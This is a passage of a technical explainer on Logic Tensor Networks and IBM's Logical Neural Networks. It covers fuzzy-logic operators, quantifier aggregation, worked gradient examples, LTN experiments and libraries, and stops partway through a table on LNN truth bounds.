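# Logic Tensor Networks and Logical Neural Networks: training neural networks with logical rules

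## Turning logical rules into numbers a network can learn from

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) and Logical Neural Networks (LNN) are two methods for training neural networks with logical rules as well as data. Both belong to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A neural network can learn to identify chairs in photographs, but it usually needs many labelled examples. A rule such as "every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest" covers all chairs, but it provides no way to find chairs, cushions or armrests in an image. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) argues for combining the two approaches because deep learning handles noisy sensory data well but needs a lot of it, while symbolic systems reuse knowledge efficiently but handle such data poorly.

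LTN and LNN both replace "true" and "false" with numbers between 0 and 1, so that a training algorithm can raise a rule's truth value in small steps.

### First-order rules

Both methods take their rules from first-order logic. Its basic statements apply a predicate, meaning a property or relation, to one or more objects: chair(o1) states that object o1 is a chair, and partOf(o2, o1) states that o2 is a part of o1. Variables such as x and y stand for objects in general. The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" join statements together, and two quantifiers fix how far a variable reaches: "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). In this notation the rule about chairs reads:

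∀x ∀y: chair(x) and partOf(y, x) → cushion(y) or armRest(y)

The part before the arrow is the antecedent, and the part after it is the consequent. Replacing x with o1 and y with o2 produces a statement about two particular objects, called an instantiation of the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues use this rule as a simplified example; real chairs also have legs.

A single rule with variables can replace many separate statements. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) uses an example with fourteen people and the rule that friendship is mutual, ∀x ∀y: F(x, y) → F(y, x). Propositional logic, which has no variables, would need 182 statements, one for each ordered pair of different people. Quantifiers can also be combined, as in ∀x ∃y: F(x, y), which means "everyone has a friend" without specifying who the friend is.

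### Why "true" and "false" give no gradient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training usually means gradient descent. The designer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the network performs badly. For each parameter θ the algorithm computes the derivative of the loss L, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter rises. It then moves the parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

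new θ = old θ − ε × ∂L/∂θ

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The procedure works only if small changes in a parameter change the loss.

A rule that can only be true or false breaks that condition. Suppose a network outputs 0.30 for "o2 is a cushion", and a threshold at 0.5 turns its outputs into true and false. If o2 is part of a chair and not an armrest, the rule is false. Raising the output to 0.40 would be progress, but the rule would stay false until the output crossed 0.5 and the truth value jumped. The derivative is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent leaves every parameter unchanged.

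This difficulty still arises in practice. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) describes a system that evaluates its rules with strict true-or-false values, which keeps them readable, but computes its gradients through a second, continuous version of the same rules. LTN and LNN use continuous values throughout.

### Truth degrees and the functions that combine them

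The continuous values come from fuzzy logic, which logicians developed for vague notions such as "tall". In fuzzy logic, each statement has a truth degree, a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). A truth degree is not in general a probability, and *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) treats the two as complementary ways of handling uncertainty. In an LTN-style system, the truth degree of chair(o1) is the output of a neural network that takes the features of o1 as input.

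Each connective then needs a function on truth degrees. The simplest is negation, which maps a truth degree a to 1 − a.

For "and", fuzzy logic uses a t-norm, a function T(a, b) that meets four conditions. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, and neither does their grouping when there are three or more. Raising an input never lowers the result. T(1, a) = a, so combining a statement with a completely true one doesn't change its truth value. Every t-norm therefore agrees with ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1, but t-norms can differ from one another for inputs in between.

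A t-conorm S(a, b) does the same work for "or". It follows from the t-norm by De Morgan's law, according to which "a or b" means "not both not-a and not-b":

S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b)

With multiplication as the t-norm, this gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or a + b − ab.

A fuzzy implication I(a, c) gives the truth value of "if a then c". It falls as the antecedent a becomes truer and rises as the consequent c becomes truer. When a and c are each 0 or 1, it matches classical logic, so it is 0 only when a is 1 and c is 0. There are two common ways to construct one. An S-implication treats "if a then c" as "not a, or c" and uses the t-conorm for "or". An R-implication uses the t-norm T, and its value is the largest number b for which T(a, b) is no greater than c. This is the highest truth value the rule can have without "a and the rule" being truer than c.

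Three families of operators recur throughout the literature.

| Family | a and b | a or b | if a then c (S-implication) | if a then c (R-implication) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 1 − a + a × c | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c / a |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise 1 − a + c | Same as the S-implication |

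Van Krieken and colleagues use the term "differentiable logic" for a logic together with a scheme for translating its formulas into differentiable loss functions. Each row of the table gives such a scheme, but the schemes behave very differently in training.

### The chair rule, worked through

Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a network that has to describe an unlabeled image containing two objects. The supervisor has no description of the image but knows the rule about chairs. The network outputs 0.9 for chair(o1), 0.95 for partOf(o2, o1), 0.5 for cushion(o2) and 0.1 for armRest(o2). Its confidence is fairly high that o1 is a chair and o2 is part of it, but which part o2 is remains uncertain.

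With the product operators and their S-implication, the truth degree of the rule for this pair of objects takes three steps:

- antecedent: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855
- consequent: 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55
- whole rule: 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55 = 0.615

(The same four outputs give 0.5 with the Gödel operators and 0.75 with the Łukasiewicz ones.) The number 0.615 is the satisfaction level of this instantiation under the current network. Multiplying out the three steps puts the whole calculation into one expression:

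1 − chair × partOf × (1 − cushion) × (1 − armRest)

The product after the minus sign measures how strongly the network's outputs indicate a violation of the rule, meaning a chair with a part that is neither a cushion nor an armrest. Each derivative comes from varying one output while holding the other three fixed. For cushion(o2), it is 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.77. The last column below shows the result of moving each output directly by 0.1 times its derivative.

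| Output | Value | Derivative of the rule's truth degree | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| cushion(o2) | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.577 |
| armRest(o2) | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.143 |
| chair(o1) | 0.9 | −0.43 | 0.857 |
| partOf(o2, o1) | 0.95 | −0.41 | 0.910 |

The step raises the truth degree of the rule from 0.615 to about 0.717.

The derivative is largest for cushion(o2), and a person would also raise that output: o2 is very probably part of a chair, so it must be a cushion or an armrest, and a cushion is more likely. The derivative for each alternative contains one minus the other alternative's output. The armrest output is 0.1, so the factor for the cushion is 0.9, while the cushion output is 0.5, so the factor for the armrest is only 0.5. The update therefore raises both outputs, but it raises the higher one more.

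The two negative derivatives are less desirable. A rule of the form "if a then c" also becomes truer when a becomes less true, so the same update makes the network less confident that o1 is a chair and that o2 is part of it. Lowering chair(o1) is the right correction if the network has mistaken a table for a chair, but the rule alone isn't enough to determine whether the network is wrong about a or c. That requires other evidence, such as a label on the image.

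Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters rather than its outputs directly, so the chain rule has to be applied once more. A parameter's effect on the rule is the sum, over all outputs, of the derivative of the rule with respect to the output (given in the table) times the derivative of the output with respect to the parameter. The second factor can considerably change how much each output contributes. Many networks end in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and has slope p(1 − p) at output p. This slope shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the outputs the network is already confident about move least. The slope is 0.25 for cushion(o2), whose output is 0.5, and 0.09 for both armRest(o2) and chair(o1). The derivative of the rule with respect to the sigmoid's input is therefore about 0.19 for the cushion, 0.04 for the armrest and −0.04 for the chair.

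The quantifier "for all" still needs a number of its own. An aggregator combines the truth degrees of all the instantiations into one, and the simplest choice is to treat "for all" as a long chain of "and" and "there exists" as a long chain of "or". Two objects can fill the places of x and y in four ways, counting the pairs in which an object is supposedly part of itself. Multiplying the four truth degrees gives van Krieken and colleagues 0.612 for the complete rule. The three additional pairs hardly matter, since the network gives very low values to partOf for each of them. The derivatives hardly change either: 0.7662 for the cushion, 0.4257 for the armrest and −0.4261 for the chair. (The paper labels these as derivatives of the loss, but their signs are those of the truth degree. The loss is minus the truth degree, summed over all rules, so that lowering the loss makes the rules truer.)

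With real data, the number of instantiations grows quickly. In a batch of 64 objects, a rule with two variables has 4,096 instantiations, and a rule with three has 262,144. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore let the system evaluate a rule on a sample of objects, though they acknowledge that the rule's truth degree then varies from sample to sample.

### From logic gates to trainable rules

The link between neurons and logic goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). Its idealised nerve cell either fires or does not, so each firing can be treated as a proposition that is true or false. A cell fires when enough of its inputs are active and no inhibitory input is. With two inputs, a threshold of two makes the cell an "and" gate and a threshold of one makes it an "or" gate, while an inhibitory input supplies "not". McCulloch and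 Pitts proved that every formula in a broad class built from these operations can be computed by some net. They also designed a net on paper for a known illusion, in which a cold object touching the skin only briefly feels hot. Their calculus assumed that the structure of the net stays fixed, and it included no procedure for learning.

Systems such as KBANN introduced learning. Towell and Shavlik built KBANN, described in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), to improve rules that were only roughly right. It translates the rules into a network in which input units represent the supporting facts, hidden units the intermediate conclusions and output units the final conclusions. It sets the weights so that the network gives the same answers as the rules, adds connections with weights near zero, and then trains the whole network on examples. A smooth function replaces the all-or-none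 threshold so that training can use a gradient. On two problems from molecular biology, Towell and Shavlik found that these networks generalised better than methods that learned from examples alone and other methods that used both rules and examples. But KBANN accepted only propositional rules, because the learning algorithms of the time could not handle variables.

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez added variables in the first paper on LTN. They represent each object as a vector of numbers and each predicate as a small network that maps such vectors to a truth degree, so a single network for "smokes" applies to every person the variable x can refer to. Truth degrees also allow the rules to be inconsistent. In the paper's example, person a smokes, a and b are friends, b does not smoke, and the friends of smokers smoke. These statements are contradictory in classical logic, but LTN searches for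 the parameters that make them, taken together, as close to true as possible.

*Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) presents LNN, which was developed at IBM Research and returns to using neurons as logic gates, as KBANN did. Riegel and colleagues observe that KBANN's neurons may stop behaving as gates once training changes their weights. LNN has a neuron for each proposition and each connective in a formula, and it constrains the weights so that an "and" neuron still behaves as "and" throughout training.

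*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends LTNs to data with an internal order, such as the frames of a video or the nodes of a graph. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (Mota, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2026) extends them to events of very different lengths, such as a kick and a counter-attack in football.

### How a rule can enter a network

Methods that turn rules into numbers differ in where they put those numbers in the system. LTN uses the rules as the training objective. The network can have any architecture, and training adjusts it to make the rules as true as possible, so Rinaldi and Serafini describe learning as "maximum satisfiability". LNN builds the rules into the network's structure, which copies the formulas neuron by neuron. *Predicate Neuron* (2026) also distinguishes between rules in a network's cost function and rules in its structure, and describes both as soft constraints,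 which penalize violations without making them impossible.

Probabilistic logic uses probabilities instead of degrees of truth. Each statement is either true or false, and its probability expresses uncertainty about which. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) discusses LTN and LNN alongside one such system, DeepProbLog, in which neural networks supply the probabilities of basic facts and a logic program applies rules to them to calculate the probability of a conclusion.

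The remaining approach is to make the rule a hard constraint by designing the network so that no setting of its parameters can break it. Arizona State University's lecture *Logic Tensor Networks* gives the example of the softmax layer at the end of many image classifiers, which enforces the rule that an object belongs to only one class. Softmax rescales the class outputs to add up to 1, so "cat" and "dog" can never both exceed 0.5 for the same image, even before training.

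## Logic Tensor Networks: rules as the training objective

In a Logic Tensor Network, the label on a training example is a logical statement. If image 1 shows a nine, the user writes nine(img1). If the user knows only that it shows an eight or a nine, the statement becomes eight(img1) or nine(img1). The rule that no image shows both digits is also a logical statement, with a variable in place of img1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2022), which has the same title as the 2016 paper that introduced the method. They argue that one language can express data, labels and background knowledge, so that very different learning tasks all become the problem of finding the parameters that make a set of formulas as true as possible. They work through classification, regression, clustering and learning relations between people,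 each on a small dataset.

### Giving the symbols numerical meanings

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) use a language called Real Logic, a version of first-order logic in which every symbol has a numerical meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic AI and Logic Tensor Networks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk by Serafini, describes LTN as a framework that "grounds first-order logic in differentiable learning systems". A grounding assigns numbers, or functions on numbers, to the symbols. The numbers are arranged in tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes. A list has one axis, a table has two, and a colour photograph has three (height, width and colour channel).

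| Symbol | Grounding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One tensor | A photograph |
| Variable | A finite sequence of tensors | The 64 photographs in a training batch |
| Function | A function from tensors to a tensor | A network that predicts a house's price from its features |
| Predicate | A function from tensors to a truth degree | A network that judges whether a photograph shows a dog |

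The user can fix a grounding in advance or let training set its parameters. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez give an example in which the whole grounding is fixed. Each document is a vector that counts how often each word occurs in it. The function that joins two documents adds their vectors, and the predicate "is similar to" is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In their example of three short documents about football and logic, joining the first two gives a document that is similar to the third to degree 0.88. The example doesn't use a neural network, but its result is a truth degree that can be combined with others using "and", "or" and "not".

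Training can adjust any symbol whose grounding has parameters. Learning a predicate amounts to classification, and learning a function amounts to regression. Learning a constant means finding a vector to represent an object that has no measured features. The "tensor" in LTN's name comes from the 2016 version, in which each predicate was a neural tensor network. Such a network multiplies the features of its input objects with one another. The 2022 version allows any differentiable function.

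Symbols also have types. If lives_in takes a person and a town, lives_in(Alice, Rome) is a valid statement and lives_in(Bob, Charlie) is not.

Real Logic differs most from ordinary logic in how it treats variables. In ordinary logic, "for all x" covers every object in the domain, including objects nobody has observed. In Real Logic, x is a list of examples, and "for all x" covers that list. A rule can therefore be almost completely true on one batch and much less true on the next. Recent systems use the same scheme with very different objects. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), the constants are loan applications, and one variable covers the approved ones. *NeSySpec* (2026), which audits aircraft specifications, uses declared records, some with an image. In the football system of Mota and colleagues, a variable can cover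 the players a detector has found in the current scene.

### One axis for each free variable

A variable is free in a formula if no quantifier binds it. LTN stores the truth degrees of a formula in a tensor with one axis for each free variable. If x stands for three people and y for two, friend(x, y) is a table with three rows and two columns, holding one truth degree for each pair.

Take the statement that everyone has an Italian friend:

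∀x ∃y: friend(x, y) and Italian(y)

LTN evaluates it from the inside out. Suppose the network for Italian gives 1.0 for the first y and 0.5 for the second. These two values form a list with a single axis, while friend(x, y) has two. LTN matches the axes by variable and repeats the list for each of the three values of x, an operation known as broadcasting. It then applies "and" element by element. With the product operator the result is:

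| | friend(x, y1) | friend(x, y2) | friend(x, y1) and Italian(y1) | friend(x, y2) and Italian(y2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| x3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each quantifier then removes an axis by combining the values along it. "There exists y" turns each row of two values into one number, leaving three numbers. "For all x" combines those three into one, the satisfaction level of the statement. Every step is an ordinary tensor operation, so gradients can flow back from the final number to the networks for friend and Italian.

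### The two generalised means

Strictly, "for all" should be the minimum of the truth degrees and "there exists" the maximum. But the minimum depends on a single instance, so all the others would get no gradient. Badreddine and colleagues use two smoother functions, both based on the generalised mean with an exponent p of at least 1. For truth degrees a₁ to aₙ:

- there exists: ((a₁^p + … + aₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)
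- for all: 1 − (((1 − a₁)^p + … + (1 − aₙ)^p) / n)^(1/p)

The second formula subtracts the generalised mean of the errors from 1. Each error is the distance of a truth degree from 1, so with p = 2 the formula gives 1 minus the root-mean-square error. The two formulas are related in the same way as the quantifiers, because "for all" means "there is no counterexample".

The exponent determines how much a few bad instances matter.

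| Exponent | "For all" on 1, 1 and 0.4 | "For all" on 99 ones and a zero | "There exists" on 0, 0 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| p = 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| p = 6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Limit as p grows | 0.40 (minimum) | 0 (minimum) | 0.60 (maximum) |

With p = 1, both functions are the ordinary average, so "everyone smokes" and "someone smokes" have the same truth degree. A high p comes closer to the logical meaning but concentrates training on the worst instances. Suppose two instances of a "for all" rule have truth degrees 0.9 and 0.6, and so errors of 0.1 and 0.4. The derivative for each instance is proportional to its error raised to the power p − 1. The two derivatives are therefore equal with p = 1, but the worse instance's is 4 times as large with p = 2 and 1,024 times as large with p = 6. If the worse instance is a mislabelled example, training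 with a high p goes almost entirely toward fitting the wrong label. Badreddine and colleagues therefore mostly train with p = 2 and switch to p = 5 to check a rule afterwards, when exceptions should count for more.

In the Italian friends example, with p = 2 throughout, "there exists" reduces the three rows to 0.64, 0.45 and 0.16, and "for all" combines these values into 0.38.

A satisfaction level therefore means little without the exponent used to compute it. The same network outputs can produce a level of 0.99 or 0.54, as the table shows, so levels from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same operators.

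### Quantifying over pairs and under conditions

By default, two variables range over every combination of their values. That is wrong for a batch of images x and their labels y, since each image belongs only with its own label. Diagonal quantification pairs the first x with the first y, the second with the second, and so on. These pairs form the diagonal of the table of combinations, and LTN never builds the rest. For 64 images and 64 labels, it evaluates 64 pairs instead of 4,096.

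Guarded quantification restricts a quantifier to objects that meet a condition. The statement "everyone has a parent among the people older than them" becomes:

∀y ∃x with age(x) > age(y): parent(x, y)

In classical logic a guard is unnecessary for "for all", because "every x that meets condition m has property q" means the same as "for every x, if m then q". In Real Logic the two can differ. In the example from Badreddine and colleagues there are three objects. The condition is false for the first and true for the other two, and the truth degrees of the property are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. With the ordinary average as "for all":

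- guard: (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75
- implication: (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.833

The implication counts the first object as fully satisfying the rule, because "if m then q" is completely true whenever m is false. The effect grows with the number of irrelevant objects. If 98 objects failed the condition instead of one, the implication would score 0.995, while the guarded rule would still score 0.75. The implication would also divide the gradient for the two relevant objects by 100 rather than by 2. Guards avoid both problems, but only where the condition is known exactly. LTN applies them as a yes-or-no filter that passes no gradient, so training can't adjust a network through the guard. If no object passes the filter, "for all" returns 1 and "there exists" returns 0.

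### From axioms to a loss

A set of formulas is a knowledge base, and its formulas are its axioms. Once every variable is bound by a quantifier, each axiom has one satisfaction level. LTN combines the levels s₁ to sₘ into a satisfaction level for the whole knowledge base, usually with the same generalised mean that it uses for "for all". The loss is then

loss = 1 − satisfaction level of the knowledge base

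The simplest example in Badreddine and colleagues is a classifier for points in a square, where points near the centre are positive and the rest are negative. The predicate A is a small network that takes the two coordinates of a point and ends in a sigmoid. The variable x₊ holds the positive examples and x₋ the negative ones, and there are two axioms:

- ∀x₊: A(x₊)
- ∀x₋: not A(x₋)

With p = 2, the first axiom's satisfaction level is 1 − √E₊, where E₊ is the average of (1 − A)² over the positive examples. The second one's is 1 − √E₋, where E₋ is the average of A² over the negative examples. Combining the two levels with p = 2 squares the errors again, which cancels the inner square roots:

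loss = √((E₊ + E₋) / 2)

Suppose A gives 0.9 and 0.6 for two positive points and 0.2 and 0.1 for two negative ones. Then E₊ is 0.085 and E₋ is 0.025. The axioms have satisfaction levels of 0.71 and 0.84, and the loss is 0.23.

This quantity is the root-mean-square error of a standard classifier, except that each class has the same total weight. With 5 positive and 45 negative examples, each positive example counts nine times as much as each negative one. So if a knowledge base contains only labels, LTN trains a network in much the same way as ordinary supervised learning, and the logic is only a notation.

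Badreddine and colleagues trained the classifier on 50 points for 1,000 passes through the data and tested it on another 50. Accuracy and satisfaction both began at about 0.5 on average and rose quickly. Accuracy can reach 100% while satisfaction is still below 1. If every positive point has an output of 0.7 and every negative point has an output below 0.5, all the points are classified correctly, but the first axiom is only 0.7 true and training continues to raise its truth value.

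### Rules about unlabelled examples

The logic starts to matter when an axiom says something that no label says. An experiment on crabs uses 200 examples, each described by five body measurements. There are four labels: blue, orange, male and female. Four axioms state that the examples labelled with each property have that property, and two more rule out impossible combinations:

- ∀x: not (blue(x) and orange(x))
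- ∀x: not (male(x) and female(x))

Let E₁ to E₄ be the average squared errors for the four labels. With the product operator, the first exclusion rule has the truth degree 1 − blue × orange for each crab. With p = 2 the whole loss is:

loss = √((E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + average of (blue × orange)² + average of (male × female)²) / 6)

The last two terms contain the network's outputs but no labels, so any crab with measurements can contribute to them, labelled or not. They also take the place of negative examples in this experiment, where no axiom states that a given blue crab isn't orange.

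Suppose the network outputs 0.8 for blue and 0.6 for orange. The product's derivative is 0.8 with respect to orange and 0.6 with respect to blue, so if training adjusted the outputs directly, it would lower both but lower orange faster. The rule therefore favours whichever colour already has the higher output, even if that colour is wrong. The rule is also satisfied when both outputs are zero, because it doesn't require a crab to have a colour. Adding that requirement takes another axiom.

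During training, Badreddine and colleagues evaluated three formulas that were not among the axioms. The truth value of "if a crab is blue, it is not orange" moved towards true, while the values of "if a crab is blue, it is orange" and "if a crab is blue, it is male" moved towards false. The first formula follows directly from the exclusion rule, so its rise confirms only that the network has fitted that rule. Evaluating a formula after training is also weaker than proving that it follows from the axioms. To check whether it does, the paper proposes a separate search for counterexamples.

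Badreddine and colleagues trained a network to cluster points without labels. They generated four groups of 50 points and used four kinds of axiom: every point belongs to some cluster, no cluster is empty, points closer together than 0.2 belong to the same cluster, and points more than 1.0 apart do not. Guards restrict the last two axioms to the near and distant pairs. The network separated the groups and reached a satisfaction level of 0.857. The data was artificial, and the user supplied the number of clusters and both distances, so although the experiment shows that a network can learn from rules alone, it doesn't show that this approach competes with specialised clustering methods.

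Regression needs an "equals" predicate that can be partly true when two values are close. In an experiment on 414 houses, the predicate's truth degree is 1 when the predicted and actual prices are the same and falls exponentially as the difference between them grows. The only axiom is that the predicted price equals the actual price, with diagonal quantification pairing each house with its own price.

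The axioms about the fourteen people from the 2016 paper contradict one another. For example, person f smokes and doesn't have cancer, but one rule states that smokers have cancer. The people have no measured features, so in the 2022 version training finds a vector of five numbers for each of them, along with the networks for "smokes", "friends" and "cancer". Training slightly changed the given facts about f and g, and for the second group of people, whose health was unknown, it inferred cancer from smoking. The rule that smoking spreads between friends was only partly satisfied, because too many of the facts conflicted with it and satisfying it fully would have lowered the overall satisfaction. A single overall score can therefore be high even when one of the rules is poorly satisfied.

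### What the user has to choose

The loss depends on the axioms and on the user's choice of connective functions, exponents, network output layers and method for combining the axioms. These choices affect both what the rules mean and how well the networks train.

For the connectives, Badreddine and colleagues use the product family with its S-implication, slightly adjusted to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding at truth degrees of 0 and 1. *NeSySpec* uses the same implication for its rule about where a visual feature must be located, because training then pushes the consequent toward true more strongly as the antecedent becomes truer.

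The exponent p can differ from rule to rule. In the example of the fourteen people, the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend have p = 6, because they should have no exceptions. The other "for all" rules have p = 2. The exponent can also change during training. For "there exists", a high p favours whichever instance already has the highest truth degree, which is a matter of chance in an untrained network. In the same example, "there exists" therefore starts at p = 1 and moves to p = 6 after 200 passes through the data. In an experiment on adding handwritten digits, keeping p at 2 from the start gave poor results, while gradually raising it from 1 to 6 was the most promising.

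The function that combines the axioms weights them equally, so an axiom about one object counts as much as an axiom about a million objects. LTN has no built-in weights for axioms, but a user can imitate one by using "and" to join an axiom to an extra statement with its own truth degree.

The choice of output layer determines whether some knowledge has to be written as a rule. For the iris dataset, which contains flowers of three species, Badreddine and colleagues use a softmax layer. It makes the scores for the species sum to 1, so the knowledge base needs no rule that a flower belongs to only one species. Accuracy came close to 100% after about 100 passes through the data, while satisfaction of the axioms kept rising and exceeded 0.8 after 500. The crabs need a sigmoid for each label, because a crab can be both blue and male. The rules that exclude incompatible labels then enter the loss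 as soft constraints. LTN can therefore combine hard constraints, built into the grounding, with soft ones in the axioms.

Each class can have its own predicate with its own network, or a single predicate P(x, l) can take the class l as its second argument. With a single predicate, the classes share one network and differ only in its last layer, and rules can quantify over the classes, as in "every flower has some species".

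### The cost of several variables

The size of a formula's tensor is the product of the lengths of its axes, so it grows as quickly as the number of instantiations. LTN has to hold all these values in memory until it has calculated the gradients.

The number of network evaluations depends on the predicates in the formula. For chair(x) and cushion(y), with 64 objects for each variable, LTN runs each network on 64 objects and then does 4,096 multiplications, which take little compute. For partOf(x, y), the network takes a pair of objects as input, so LTN runs it 4,096 times. Relations between objects are therefore the part of a knowledge base that takes the most compute, although they are what first-order logic adds to propositional logic.

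Diagonal quantifiers and smaller batches reduce the amount of computation. A guard limits which truth degrees are aggregated, but an implementation may still calculate the full table first. Badreddine and colleagues measured running times only on adding digits. On batches of 32 examples, an LTN test step took 3.44 milliseconds for adding single digits and 5.72 for adding two-digit numbers, compared with 1.45 and 2.10 for an ordinary network. They conclude that the running times are of the same order of magnitude. But the rules in this task use diagonal quantifiers, which match images one to one, so the measurements don't show how running time grows when several variables range freely over a batch.

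### LTNtorch

The first versions of LTN used Google's TensorFlow library. *LTNtorch* (Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli, 2024) describes an implementation for PyTorch, another widely used library for neural networks. Its example is a classifier that tells dogs from cats, with one predicate, Dog, which is a convolutional network. The two axioms are that Dog is true of every dog picture and that it is false of every cat picture.

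The training loop differs from an ordinary one in only a few lines. At each step, the program assigns the next batch of dog pictures to one variable and the next batch of cat pictures to the other. It evaluates the two axioms, combines their satisfaction levels and subtracts the result from 1 to get the loss. PyTorch then calculates the gradients and updates the network as usual. A user can therefore add rules to an existing image classifier without redesigning it, as long as its outputs lie between 0 and 1. After training, Dog works as a normal classifier and makes predictions without using the axioms.

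Users of LTNtorch build formulas from Python objects instead of writing them as text. One drawback, according to Rinaldi and Serafini, is that the library cannot detect that a predicate has the wrong kind of input until data arrives, and it may miss the error even then if PyTorch can broadcast the tensors to compatible shapes.

### Structural LTN: time, sequences and graphs

A variable in LTN is a flat list of objects. Rinaldi and Serafini's Structural LTN (sLTN), released in August 2026, handles data with an internal order by adding axes for positions inside an object. A video variable can have one axis for the videos in the batch and another for time, and quantifiers can range over either. Tables mark which positions are related, such as which one comes next in a sequence or which nodes are linked in a graph. Without these additions, sLTN gives the same results as the original LTN.

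The main example uses artificial videos made from images of handwritten digits. In some of them a digit gradually appears and then stays. In the others it disappears again at least once. The label of a video of the first kind is its digit, and the label of the second kind is "unknown". Three networks look at the videos: "digit" classifies a single frame, "complete" judges whether the digit is fully visible in a frame, and "appear" judges a whole video together with a candidate label. The knowledge base has five rules:

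- The network for "appear" accepts each video with its own label.
- If a digit appears and stays, every complete frame shows the digit named in the label.
- In such a video, if one frame is complete, so is the next.
- In such a video, the frames that are not complete count as "unknown".
- In such a video, the first frame is not complete and the last one is.

Only the first rule has the form of ordinary supervision. The frames aren't labeled as complete or incomplete, so the meaning of "complete" has to come from the other four rules.

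The third rule shows how the axes work. A batch of 32 videos with 8 frames each of 28 by 28 pixels is a tensor of size 32 × 8 × 1 × 28 × 28, where the 1 is the single grey channel. "Complete" turns each frame into one truth degree, giving a 32 × 8 table. The rule compares a frame at time t with a frame at time t′, so the implication has a value for every pair of times in each video, or 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 values. The relation "next" is an 8 × 8 table with ones where t′ comes directly after t and zeros elsewhere. As a guard, it keeps 7 of the 64 pairs for each video. "For all t and t′" then removes both time axes, leaving one number per video. The rule combines each number with the judgement that the digit appears and stays, and "for all x" reduces the 32 results to one.

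Guards in sLTN can be soft as well as exact. A soft guard gives each object a weight between 0 and 1, and the quantifier takes a weighted mean. In the example with truth degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the exact guard excluded the first object and gave 0.75. Including that object with weight 0.5 lowers the result to (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 2.5 = 0.64. The weights can come from a formula, so a network's output can determine how much each object counts.

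Rinaldi and Serafini also address the risk that a high overall score hides a rule with a low one. sLTN can keep a separate loss for each rule and calculate each rule's gradient before combining them. One of the available methods, PCGrad, adjusts the gradients to reduce conflicts between them. The library reports every rule's satisfaction level during training, so users can see which rules are poorly satisfied.

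sLTN also lets users write formulas as text, which it checks against a list of declared symbols before training starts. It broadcasts the inputs to a connective instead of making full-size copies of them, which saves memory when an axis is long, though the result is still full size. By default, sLTN uses the R-implication of the product family, whereas Badreddine and colleagues use the S-implication, so the same axioms can produce a different loss in the two systems unless the user sets the operators explicitly.

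Rinaldi and Serafini present the video example as a tutorial rather than a benchmark. They acknowledge that sLTN has been tried only on illustrative examples and still needs systematic testing and better-founded schedules for the exponent p.

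## Logical Neural Networks: rules as the network itself

Each neuron in a Logical Neural Network (LNN) stands for one statement or connective, so a person can tell which part of a formula it computes. Riegel and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of the design. A user can read the trained network as a set of weighted formulas, trace the steps behind an answer, and control the network by adding formulas. *Neural=Symbolic* (Riegel, 2021) describes the network and the formulas as two representations of the same model, and contrasts this with LTN, where the nodes inside a predicate's network have no meaning of their own.

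After training, LTN no longer uses its axioms, whereas LNN makes predictions by drawing conclusions from its formulas.

(Some papers also use the abbreviation LNN for networks of two-input logic gates, in which training selects the gates from data and no user-written formula sets the structure. Those networks are unrelated to IBM's.)

### One neuron for each part of a formula

The syntax tree of a formula shows how its parts combine. For the rule about chairs, applied to objects o1 and o2, the arrow is at the top, "and" and "or" are below it, and the four statements chair(o1), partOf(o2, o1), cushion(o2) and armRest(o2) are at the bottom. LNN turns each of these seven nodes into a neuron.

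Adding the rule "if o2 is a cushion, then o2 is soft" takes only two more neurons, one for soft(o2) and one for the new arrow, because both rules use the same neuron for cushion(o2). The network consists of the syntax trees of all the formulas, joined at the statements they share. A conclusion from one rule can reach another rule through these shared neurons.

### Truth bounds

Each neuron stores a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the truth degree of its part of the formula. Unlike a single number, these bounds distinguish a half-true statement, [0.5, 0.5], from one about which there is no information, [0, 1].

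The user also chooses a threshold α, greater than 0.5 and at most 1, above which a truth degree counts as true. A degree below 1 − α counts as false. This gives four main states:

| State | Lower bound | Upper bound | Example with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | At least α | At least α | [0.95, 1] |
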